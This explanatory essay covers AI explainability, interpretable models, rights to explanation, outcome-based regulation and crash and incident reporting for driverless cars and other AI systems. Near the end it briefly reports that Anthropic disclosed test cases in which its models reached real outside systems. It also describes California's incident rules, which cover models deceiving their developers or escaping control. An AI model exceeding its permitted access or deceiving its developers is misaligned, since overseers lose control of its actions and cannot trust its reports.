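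Their complaint is easiest to see with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a program but don't show how the program interpreted them. In one published example, a photograph's heat map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as its heat map of the evidence for a flute. A radiologist who sees the relevant part of a lung highlighted may feel reassured even if the program has misinterpreted it.

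Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a study that compared seven heat-map methods with human experts on X-rays showing ten common conditions. Harvard Catalyst quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's leaders, as saying that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

### Models that people can read

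The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable, but in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) she argues that developers should instead build models people can understand in the first place. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person relying on it can't tell which cases those are.

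Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
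- a person of any age with more than three priors

On data from Broward County, Florida, the short model was about as accurate as COMPAS. It is also much easier to check. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the share of 130-item forms with at least one mistake is

*1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%*

A defendant can spot a wrong age or number of priors, but would struggle to find one wrong entry among 130 without knowing which entries matter.

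Rudin calls it a myth that models must be less interpretable to be more accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on the same data. The larger gains came from understanding the results well enough to find and correct problems in the data.

Where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, courts should use the readable one. The choice is harder when nobody has built an equally good readable model. Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but most of Rudin's examples involve records with meaningful entries, such as age or debt. Good readable models are harder to build for images and driving. If a readable program found 78 of every 100 cancers and an opaque one found 80, insisting on the readable one would mean missing two more.

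That could still be worthwhile if reading the model prevented worse errors. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk accurately reflected their past hospital outcomes. Researchers noticed the danger because a simpler model, trained on the same records, contained the pattern as a plain rule. A randomized trial might also have exposed the problem, but only after doctors had sent some of those patients home.

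Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems worth adopting even for those who side with London, because it would show how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using an interpretable model.

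### What a refused applicant is owed

A low average error rate is not much of an answer to someone whom a bank has wrongly refused a loan. Imagine a lender whose model handles 100,000 applications and makes the wrong decision in only 2% of them:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 94,000 | 1,000 | 95,000 |
| Refused | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

Suppose a lender's AI system refuses 5,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom would have repaid. The lender can't identify those 1,000 from its results, because someone who never got a loan has no record of repaying it. An explanation gives them a chance to find the error. For example, an applicant who learns that the lender counted a large debt can point out that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

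Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to comment on an institution's rules, plan how to meet them, and challenge mistakes. Self-advocacy matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as the welfare system or the credit market.

One of Vredenburgh's cases is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal employment regulator. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that they would seldom recognise a score alone as evidence of unfair treatment. They need to know what the employer thought the test measured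 and why it was relevant to the job.

Vredenburgh would require organisations to give people a general account of the rules and the reasons for them, but not to publish their code. Organisations would also have to provide free expert help, like that of a welfare caseworker. When a system imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, and nobody can explain how to satisfy its rules, she would not allow its use.

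European law already provides part of this. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, though lawyers dispute whether that amounts to a right to explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit, letting a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain clearly the system's role in a decision about them and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not driving, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

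A bank could probably comply with Article 86 by telling an applicant that a credit score weighed heavily in the decision and that a short loan history had lowered the score. That explains one decision, but Article 86 doesn't require the bank to use a readable model or publish its error rate. The explanation also may not show whether the rule is fair. Taylor points out that a long loan history might count because it shows that someone handles credit responsibly, or only because it goes along with being well off.

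Taylor doubts that there is a right to explanation. With the most complex systems, it may be impossible to say reliably which facts determined the outcome, and asking software for its reasons may not make sense. A general right would also demand far more openness than anyone asked of bank managers. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) likewise argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

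Taylor would instead judge these systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object, whatever goes on inside it. This approach works well for patterns that affect whole groups. It helps much less when one applicant has a false debt on file, and Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well the approach can protect fairness and individual autonomy. Applicants who want reasons can also ask the bank, since it chose to use the model and its staff can say why they think loan history matters.

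Some critics of explanations make a similar concession. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic and colleagues, 2021) warns against requiring after-the-fact explanations of black-box systems. But Pearson quotes Babic and colleagues as accepting that in some contexts people may prefer a less accurate, interpretable system as "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

### When results are enough

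To rely on an incident rate, someone has to count the harm, compare it with what would have happened otherwise, and act on the answer in time. Results can therefore justify using a system without an explanation only under these conditions:

- People can observe the harm. If they can't, a bad system will look good.
- The harm appears soon, before the developer has replaced the system with a different one.
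- It is frequent enough to give a reasonably precise rate.
- Evaluators can attribute it to the system, usually through a fair comparison group.
- Society can tolerate the harm that occurs while the data accumulate.

The rule of three helps with the last condition. Showing that a rate is below some limit *r* takes 3 ÷ *r* uses without an event. Over that many uses, a system whose true rate was exactly *r* would cause, on average,

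*r × (3 ÷ r) = 3 events*

A city has to put up with three events while it finds out that a system isn't good enough, whether the limit on their rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion. What matters is therefore how bad each event is, since a city can tolerate three dented bumpers but not three epidemics.

| | Driving | Cancer screening | Hiring | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Yes | Missed cancers, but not needless treatment | Group differences, but few individual mistakes | Usually |
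| Soon | Yes | About two years, longer for deaths | Group differences, yes | Perhaps not for years |
| Frequent enough | Injuries yes, deaths barely | Yes, in a large trial | Yes, at large employers | No |
| Attributable | Mostly | Yes, with randomization | Partly | Often not |
| Tolerable meanwhile | Yes, if the fleet starts small | Yes, with radiologists involved | Only with a way to appeal | No |

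Driving comes closest to meeting all five. Injury crashes are visible and common enough to count, and human drivers cause them too, so delaying a safer service means more injuries. A good injury record can therefore justify letting a service continue even if nobody can fully explain its software. Engineers still need to know why a car passed a school bus so that they can fix the fault, and investigators need to reconstruct individual crashes.

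Judging by results also works well in cancer screening, because a randomized trial, like the one in Sweden, can show whether the program caused them. A patient whose cancer was missed is also protected by the saved mammogram, which a second radiologist can examine to say whether the tumour was visible, without knowing how the program works.

Good results are a much weaker substitute for explanations in hiring, because an employer sees how the people it hired turn out but not how the people it rejected would have done. It can compare selection rates between groups, and American regulators treat it as a warning sign when one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. If an employer interviews 120 of 400 men and 80 of 400 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's rate is 67% of the men's. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify any woman who should have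 had an interview. The comparison also protects only recorded groups, and an employer may have no record of which applicants have bipolar disorder. Hiring therefore needs both published results and explanations of individual decisions.

Catastrophic misuse, such as someone using an AI system to help make a biological weapon, meets almost none of the conditions for judging a system by its results. By the rule of three, ruling out a 1% yearly chance of such an attack would take about 300 years without one, and neither the system nor the world could change in that time. An explanation of how the model works might help its developer find dangerous abilities, but it wouldn't reveal what a user intends. Safety from this kind of misuse depends on precautions taken before an attack happens.

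### Requiring results, designs or management

Regulators face a similar choice about what to require. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by whether they apply to how a company plans, how it acts or what it produces. Applied to driverless taxis, the options might look like this:

| What the rule covers | Example | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|
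| Design | Every car must have a backup braking system | Which design is safe |
| Results | No more than one injury crash per million miles | How much harm occurs |
| Management | The company must identify hazards, plan for them and keep records | Whether the planning is sound |

A rule about results leaves engineers free to find the cheapest or best way to meet it. A design rule limits that freedom and can become outdated when the technology changes. Rudin's proposed ban on unnecessary black boxes would be a design rule, although it depends on comparing results.

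In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless warns that requiring results can go wrong. He gives the example of Volkswagen, which evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Other companies complied honestly with standards that were too narrow. American regulators required medicine containers that children couldn't open, but many adults found them hard to open too and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a test that used dummies the size of an average man, but they put children and smaller adults at additional risk. A limit on injury crashes would be just as narrow if it didn't cover vehicles that block ambulances.

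Coglianese and Lazer think management rules work best when companies differ greatly and regulators find it hard to measure the results. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that both conditions hold for AI. Coglianese and Crum accept that a performance test can be reasonable for a narrow product. An AI-assisted braking system, for example, should pass the same test as any other brakes. But a general-purpose model has too many uses for a regulator to list every result that matters.

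Coglianese and Crum find a mixture of approaches in the EU's AI Act. It bans some practices outright and sets standards for training data, but it also makes developers of high-risk systems manage risks throughout a system's life. Some evidence from other industries suggests that rules requiring companies to manage risks can work. They cite studies that found less foodborne illness after food companies had to plan for hazards, and less toxic air pollution in states with laws on pollution planning.

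The drawback is that good management is hard to define and doesn't guarantee a good product. Where harm happens often enough to be counted, regulators can and should check the plans against the results, as Waymo's failed freeway fix shows.

Regulators can't rely on accident rates to judge the risk of rare catastrophes. More than 2,000 people died after an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. American regulators responded with a 1992 rule that required companies handling large amounts of dangerous chemicals to work out what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it and make sure that staff followed them. A similar rule for powerful AI models could require developers to test whether a model helps people build weapons, restrict who can use it, and rehearse what they would do if someone got past the restrictions. Outside inspectors would need to repeat some of those tests.

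## What regulated operators must report and publish

A regulator can check a company's safety plans against its results only if the company reports those results fully and honestly. American law requires driverless car companies to report their crashes but not their mileage, so anyone who wants to calculate a crash rate depends on companies choosing to publish their mileage.

### What outsiders need

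Someone who wants to check a claim such as "82% fewer injury crashes" needs five things:

- **Every qualifying event**, including those in which someone else was at fault.
- **Exposure** over the same period, broken down by place and by mode, such as driverless or supervised.
- **Definitions** that another person could apply to the same records and get the same count.
- **The software version** for both the events and the miles, because a release with more crashes may simply have driven further.
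- **A penalty for concealment**, since the operator usually holds the best evidence.

Suppose a company reports 30 crashes in 20 million miles, or 1.5 per million miles. Its supervised cars had 10 of those crashes in 15 million miles, and its driverless cars had 20 in 5 million. The driverless rate is then 4 per million miles, six times the supervised rate, but readers couldn't work that out from the combined figures.

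Without a penalty for underreporting, honest companies are at a disadvantage. If two fleets each have 50 injury crashes over the same distance and one leaves 15 out of its report, that fleet will look 30% safer.

### Cruise's crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

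NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which Cruise agreed to in September 2024, describes what the company reported. On October 3, 2023, Cruise gave the regulator a video of the whole event, but its written report that day left out everything the car did after it first stopped. Its ten-day report on October 11 left out the same part. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested.

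Cruise reported the crash, which another driver had caused, but left out that its car had dragged a person trapped underneath. The omission did not change Cruise's crash count, but it hid a dangerous fault in the software that had moved the car. Penalties therefore have to cover misleading descriptions of crashes as well as unreported crashes.

| Who acted | Sanction |
|---|---|
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless cars |
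| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 fine |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) describes the criminal charge as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors do not pursue the charge while the company keeps to agreed terms. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the agreement will last three years.

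The fines total about $2.1 million. SFist (2024) reports that the injured woman received a settlement said to be between $8 million and $12 million. NHTSA's share of the fines is close to what a strict count of days would give. The first report stayed incomplete for 31 days and the second for 23, so if each was a separate violation, today's maximum of $27,874 a day would come to about $1.5 million. The order doesn't explain how the two sides agreed on that amount, and it also covers Cruise's other reports, four of which the company had to amend.

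Losing permission to operate did Cruise far more damage. Fortune (2024) reports that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California's regulators had called the cars a danger to the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, so it's hard to say how much of the punishment was for the concealment.

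The consent order also made Cruise report almost everything on the list above. Every 90 days it had to give NHTSA the number of its vehicles and the miles they drove, by zip code and mode of operation. It also had to report important software updates, known traffic violations, and the safety measures and thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or cut back. No federal rule requires these reports from companies that haven't broken the rules, and the order didn't require Cruise to publish any of it.

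### How the American rules measure up

The Standing General Order, the federal crash-reporting rule, meets some of these needs much better than others.

| What outsiders need | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Every qualifying event | Serious crashes and many minor ones, if the company hears about them |
| Exposure | Nothing |
| Mode of operation | A field for the type of driver, which doesn't separate remote driving from remote advice |
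| Definitions | Fixed triggers for a report, but an injury scale that differs from the police one |
| Software version | A field that companies may keep confidential |
| Penalty | Up to $27,874 per violation per day |

The order has still helped find defects. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems, and 787 involving driver assistance, from mid-June to the end of 2025. The agency says its contact with companies under the current order contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026.

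California goes further on mileage, as its utilities commission requires companies that carry passengers in automated vehicles to report the miles they drive. That rule covers only one state, so it can't supply the mileage for a national study.

States also hold the strongest sanction because they decide who may run a driverless service, while NHTSA can fine a company or press it to recall its cars. But NHTSA says federal law forbids it to share confidential parts of crash reports with state governments, so a state that wants that information has to collect it itself.

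### The 2026 argument over renewal

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) proposed in March to keep the order for three more years. NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most supported renewal but suggested changes. In May, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged.

Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields in a crash report: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Tesla had used the rule to hide the descriptions of all its robotaxi crashes until the month Consumer Reports objected. NHTSA replied that it must follow federal confidentiality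 law and would keep reviewing what it could release. But NHTSA chose which fields companies may claim as confidential, so it has some room to shorten that list.

A second complaint from Consumer Reports concerns crashes that a company never hears about. The duty to report starts when the company receives notice, and a carmaker that doesn't collect crash data from its vehicles will learn of fewer crashes. Ford learned of a fatal Texas crash involving its BlueCruise driver assistance two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars but had not designed the system to transmit information about crashes.

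Consumer Reports wants any company with the technology to monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report their crashes. NHTSA answered that notice can already come from any source, but that doesn't address companies that choose not to look for crashes. This gap mainly affects data on privately owned cars, since a robotaxi operator is likely to notice when one of its cars crashes.

State officials worried that minor crashes could go unreported. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argues that patterns of small failures can reveal a defect before it hurts anyone. It gives the example of an automated car that fails to avoid an approaching vehicle. If the damage is slight, the company may no longer have to report the crash.

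The association overstates how much the 2025 changes removed. It describes the $1,000 damage threshold as an additional condition, but a crash below it still counts if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The association also asks for a field on whether the car was within its design conditions. The form already has this field, though companies may hide the answer.

NHTSA set the threshold because minor bumps seldom lead to action, which is a good reason not to investigate each one. But the association is more interested in patterns across many crashes, and those are hard to interpret without mileage data.

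Some commenters also wanted independent verification. NHTSA rejected this because checking each report first would delay it, and said it already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. It could avoid the delay by auditing a random sample afterwards against video. If a company had misdescribed 10% of its crashes, an audit of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time:

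*1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%*

### The burden on companies

Carmakers argued against the order in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Public Comments* (2026). NHTSA estimates the total burden at 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 for each of the 110 companies it expects the order to cover. The Alliance calls this too low because carmakers have to review every crash they hear about, not just the ones they report. From 2018 to 2022, they submitted an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under a separate federal rule. Many of the vehicles involved had no driver assistance, but about half of new cars now offer a system that both steers and controls speed.

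NHTSA's estimate allows two hours to compile and submit a report, but no time to review crashes that a company then finds it needn't report. At 15 minutes each, 18,000 such reviews would add 4,500 hours.

But NHTSA may also have overestimated the number of reports. It expects 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving driver assistance. At the rate reported in the second half of 2025, there would be about 950 and 1,450 a year. The fleets are growing, so the gap should narrow, but for now the reporting itself probably takes much less time than the official estimate.

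The Alliance wants to end reporting for driver assistance. It argues that the driver remains in control and that NHTSA can learn about defects from other sources. NHTSA disagrees, since these reports have contributed to many investigations. The Alliance also wants companies to report a crash only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, rather than 30, in line with a UN regulation. NHTSA kept the 30-second window because people may be confused when they take over and because changing it would make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

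The Alliance objects to the reporting burden, but it also complains that the crash data have limited use because nobody has adjusted them for the number of vehicles or miles driven. This limitation is also the best argument for collecting mileage data.

### What a mileage rule could look like

Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month, by location and by whether the cars were driverless or supervised. They also want NHTSA to ban companies from redacting entire crash narratives, use the same injury scale as the police, adopt standard codes for damage, and mark one main record for each crash. They read every narrative for their own study, nearly all of them partly redacted, and consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

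NHTSA declined to add mileage to its reporting requirements, saying that it can request the data during an investigation. That works if the regulator already suspects a problem, but it may need mileage data to detect one.

Reporting mileage would probably add a modest amount of work. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. If each spent two hours a month on a mileage table, the same time as for a crash report, the annual burden would rise by 1,608 hours, or about 8%. At eight hours a month, the total would be 25,640 hours, below the 31,319 that NHTSA estimated for the previous version of the order. Companies would also have some setup costs, but an operator that bills passengers, services its cars and plans expansion must already know roughly how far those cars drive.

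Confidentiality is a more serious objection, because competitors could use weekly mileage by zip code to see where a company is expanding and how busy its cars are. A company testing ten cars may have more to lose than one running thousands. But monthly totals by city, published a few months late, would reveal much less and still be enough to calculate a useful crash rate. Waymo already publishes its driverless mileage in more detail than that, and Tesla began releasing weekly totals in October 2026, so it's hard to argue that basic mileage figures must stay secret.

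NHTSA has another chance to require it in the rule it is preparing, which would make the Standing General Order a permanent regulation. The agency says the public may then be able to comment on the order's nature and scope.

### The planned federal performance rule

A separate planned rule on how automated cars should perform could also affect what companies have to measure. The Office of Management and Budget's *View Rule* page lists it as Automated Driving Systems Performance Assessment (RIN 2127-AM99). NHTSA intends to identify the skills a car needs, tests for each skill, and related "metrics to predict and to track safety outcomes."

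If companies had to report both the test results and the outcomes, researchers could check whether fleets that do well on the tests injure fewer people. But it is unclear from the page whether companies would have to report the outcomes, or whether anyone would publish them.

The first step is an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes any wording. NHTSA scheduled it for October 2026. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) described it in September as still under development, and NHTSA does not appear to have published it by early December. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview reported by Claims Journal that he hoped to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency would still have to publish a full proposal, take comments on it and write a final rule.

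Other federal plans are less definite. Holland & Knight (2026) quotes a letter in which the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for mandatory safety management systems and "national data-sharing initiatives", without specifying whether the data would include mileage. An earlier proposal, NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, would have set up a voluntary scheme partly to improve public transparency. The Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped* lists the same rulemaking under a new title, "Exemption and Demonstration Framework for Automated Driving Systems", which omits transparency.

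### Reporting duties elsewhere

Regulators of other AI systems, and of driverless cars in other countries, also focus on incidents. None of the reporting duties below clearly gives the public both a count of harmful events and the amount of use needed to turn that count into a rate.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Exposure | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers tell national authorities about serious incidents | Not required in incident reports | No general duty to publish the reports |
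| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Companies will give the government the information that regulations require | Depends on the regulations | Annual government reports on performance |
| UN rules on automated driving | Manufacturers tell the authority that approved the vehicle | Not part of the incident notice for driver assistance | The notice goes to the authority, not the public |
| US medical devices, including AI | Manufacturers and hospitals tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No total for use of the device | A searchable database of individual reports |
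| California's frontier AI law | Developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | No | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The article doesn't prescribe a rate, though a provider could include exposure in its monitoring plan. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have up to 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

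These duties were supposed to take effect in August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as toys. Articles 72 and 73 will have little practical effect until then. They also don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

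Incident reports will be a poor guide to how often hiring software discriminates, even when the reporting requirements apply. A rejected applicant seldom knows enough to complain, and a provider can't report a breach that nobody has noticed. The monitoring that Article 72 requires could detect discrimination if employers share their selection rates with the provider.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver. Ministers must monitor the performance of authorised vehicles and publish annual reports. They can also require police forces and local authorities to report incidents, which would provide a check on the companies' own accounts. The Act makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties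 if someone dies or is seriously injured.

This is the most promising of the five for judging results, but the government doesn't plan to have the full system running until the second half of 2027. How useful its annual reports are will depend on regulations that set what companies must record. If a report gave only a national average for all companies, readers couldn't tell whether one of them was dangerous.

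The UN's global rules adopted in June 2026 require monitoring and reporting once cars are in use. An existing UN regulation on driver assistance already requires manufacturers to tell the approval authority "as soon as practical" about any safety-critical occurrence they learn of if the system was on in the five seconds before it.

The United States voted for the global rules, but they don't bind companies there until NHTSA writes them into American regulations. American carmakers also certify their own vehicles, so the country has no approval authority to receive the reports.

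**Medical devices.** Manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that could plausibly cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death. Anyone can search the published reports, which makes this system more open than the others in the table.

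The FDA warns that these reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how often doctors used the device. AI makes underreporting worse. If a program misses a tumour and the patient is diagnosed two years later, the hospital may not connect the diagnosis to the miss, or may attribute the miss to the radiologist. A trial like the Swedish one would count that cancer whether or not anyone blamed the software.

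Since January 2026, **California** has required developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers a few grave events, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

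Anthropic probably wasn't legally required to report the cases in which its models reached real outside systems during tests, since it reported no injuries and found no attempt at concealment, but it disclosed them anyway. The lack of exposure data matters less here than for cars, because a rate based on so few events would be useless. A detailed account of each event would be far more valuable, and an anonymised summary may leave out the details that other developers need.

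California's separate law on companion chatbots has a weakness more like that of the Standing General Order. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise could mean more users, more distress or better detection. If operators also published the number of users and conversations, readers could at least tell whether growth explained the rise.

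### Telling a regulator and telling the public

A company can give a regulator material it could not reasonably publish, such as raw video of an injured person or details of its software. NHTSA could uncover Cruise's omission because it had the video. A regulator can also ask follow-up questions, compare figures that companies keep from each other, and act before an investigation is public.

When operators report only to the regulator, outsiders have to trust it to examine the figures. A busy agency may never compare two companies' crash rates, and a sympathetic one may not want to. If the figures are public, insurers, cities and researchers can make the comparison themselves. They can also dispute each other's methods, as Waymo and IIHS do over human drivers in San Francisco. That disagreement is useful only because both sides published enough for others to see why they differ.

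Publication can help companies too, as when Tesla's restored narratives corrected some of the more damaging guesses about its crashes.

One good reason to keep some reports private, even when they contain no trade secrets, is that people are more candid when a report won't embarrass them. American pilots, for example, can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before publishing the lessons, and regulators usually waive penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. Remote operators and test drivers could use a similar system for near misses that their employers aren't legally required to report.

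That protection suits voluntary reports, though, and pilots can't use it to hide an accident. Driverless car companies could sensibly publish every reportable crash, with its severity, software version and a factual description, and their monthly mileage by city and mode. They would give video and technical explanations only to the regulator. Someone in Austin could then work out how often each company's taxis crash there, and the regulator would have the evidence to find out why.
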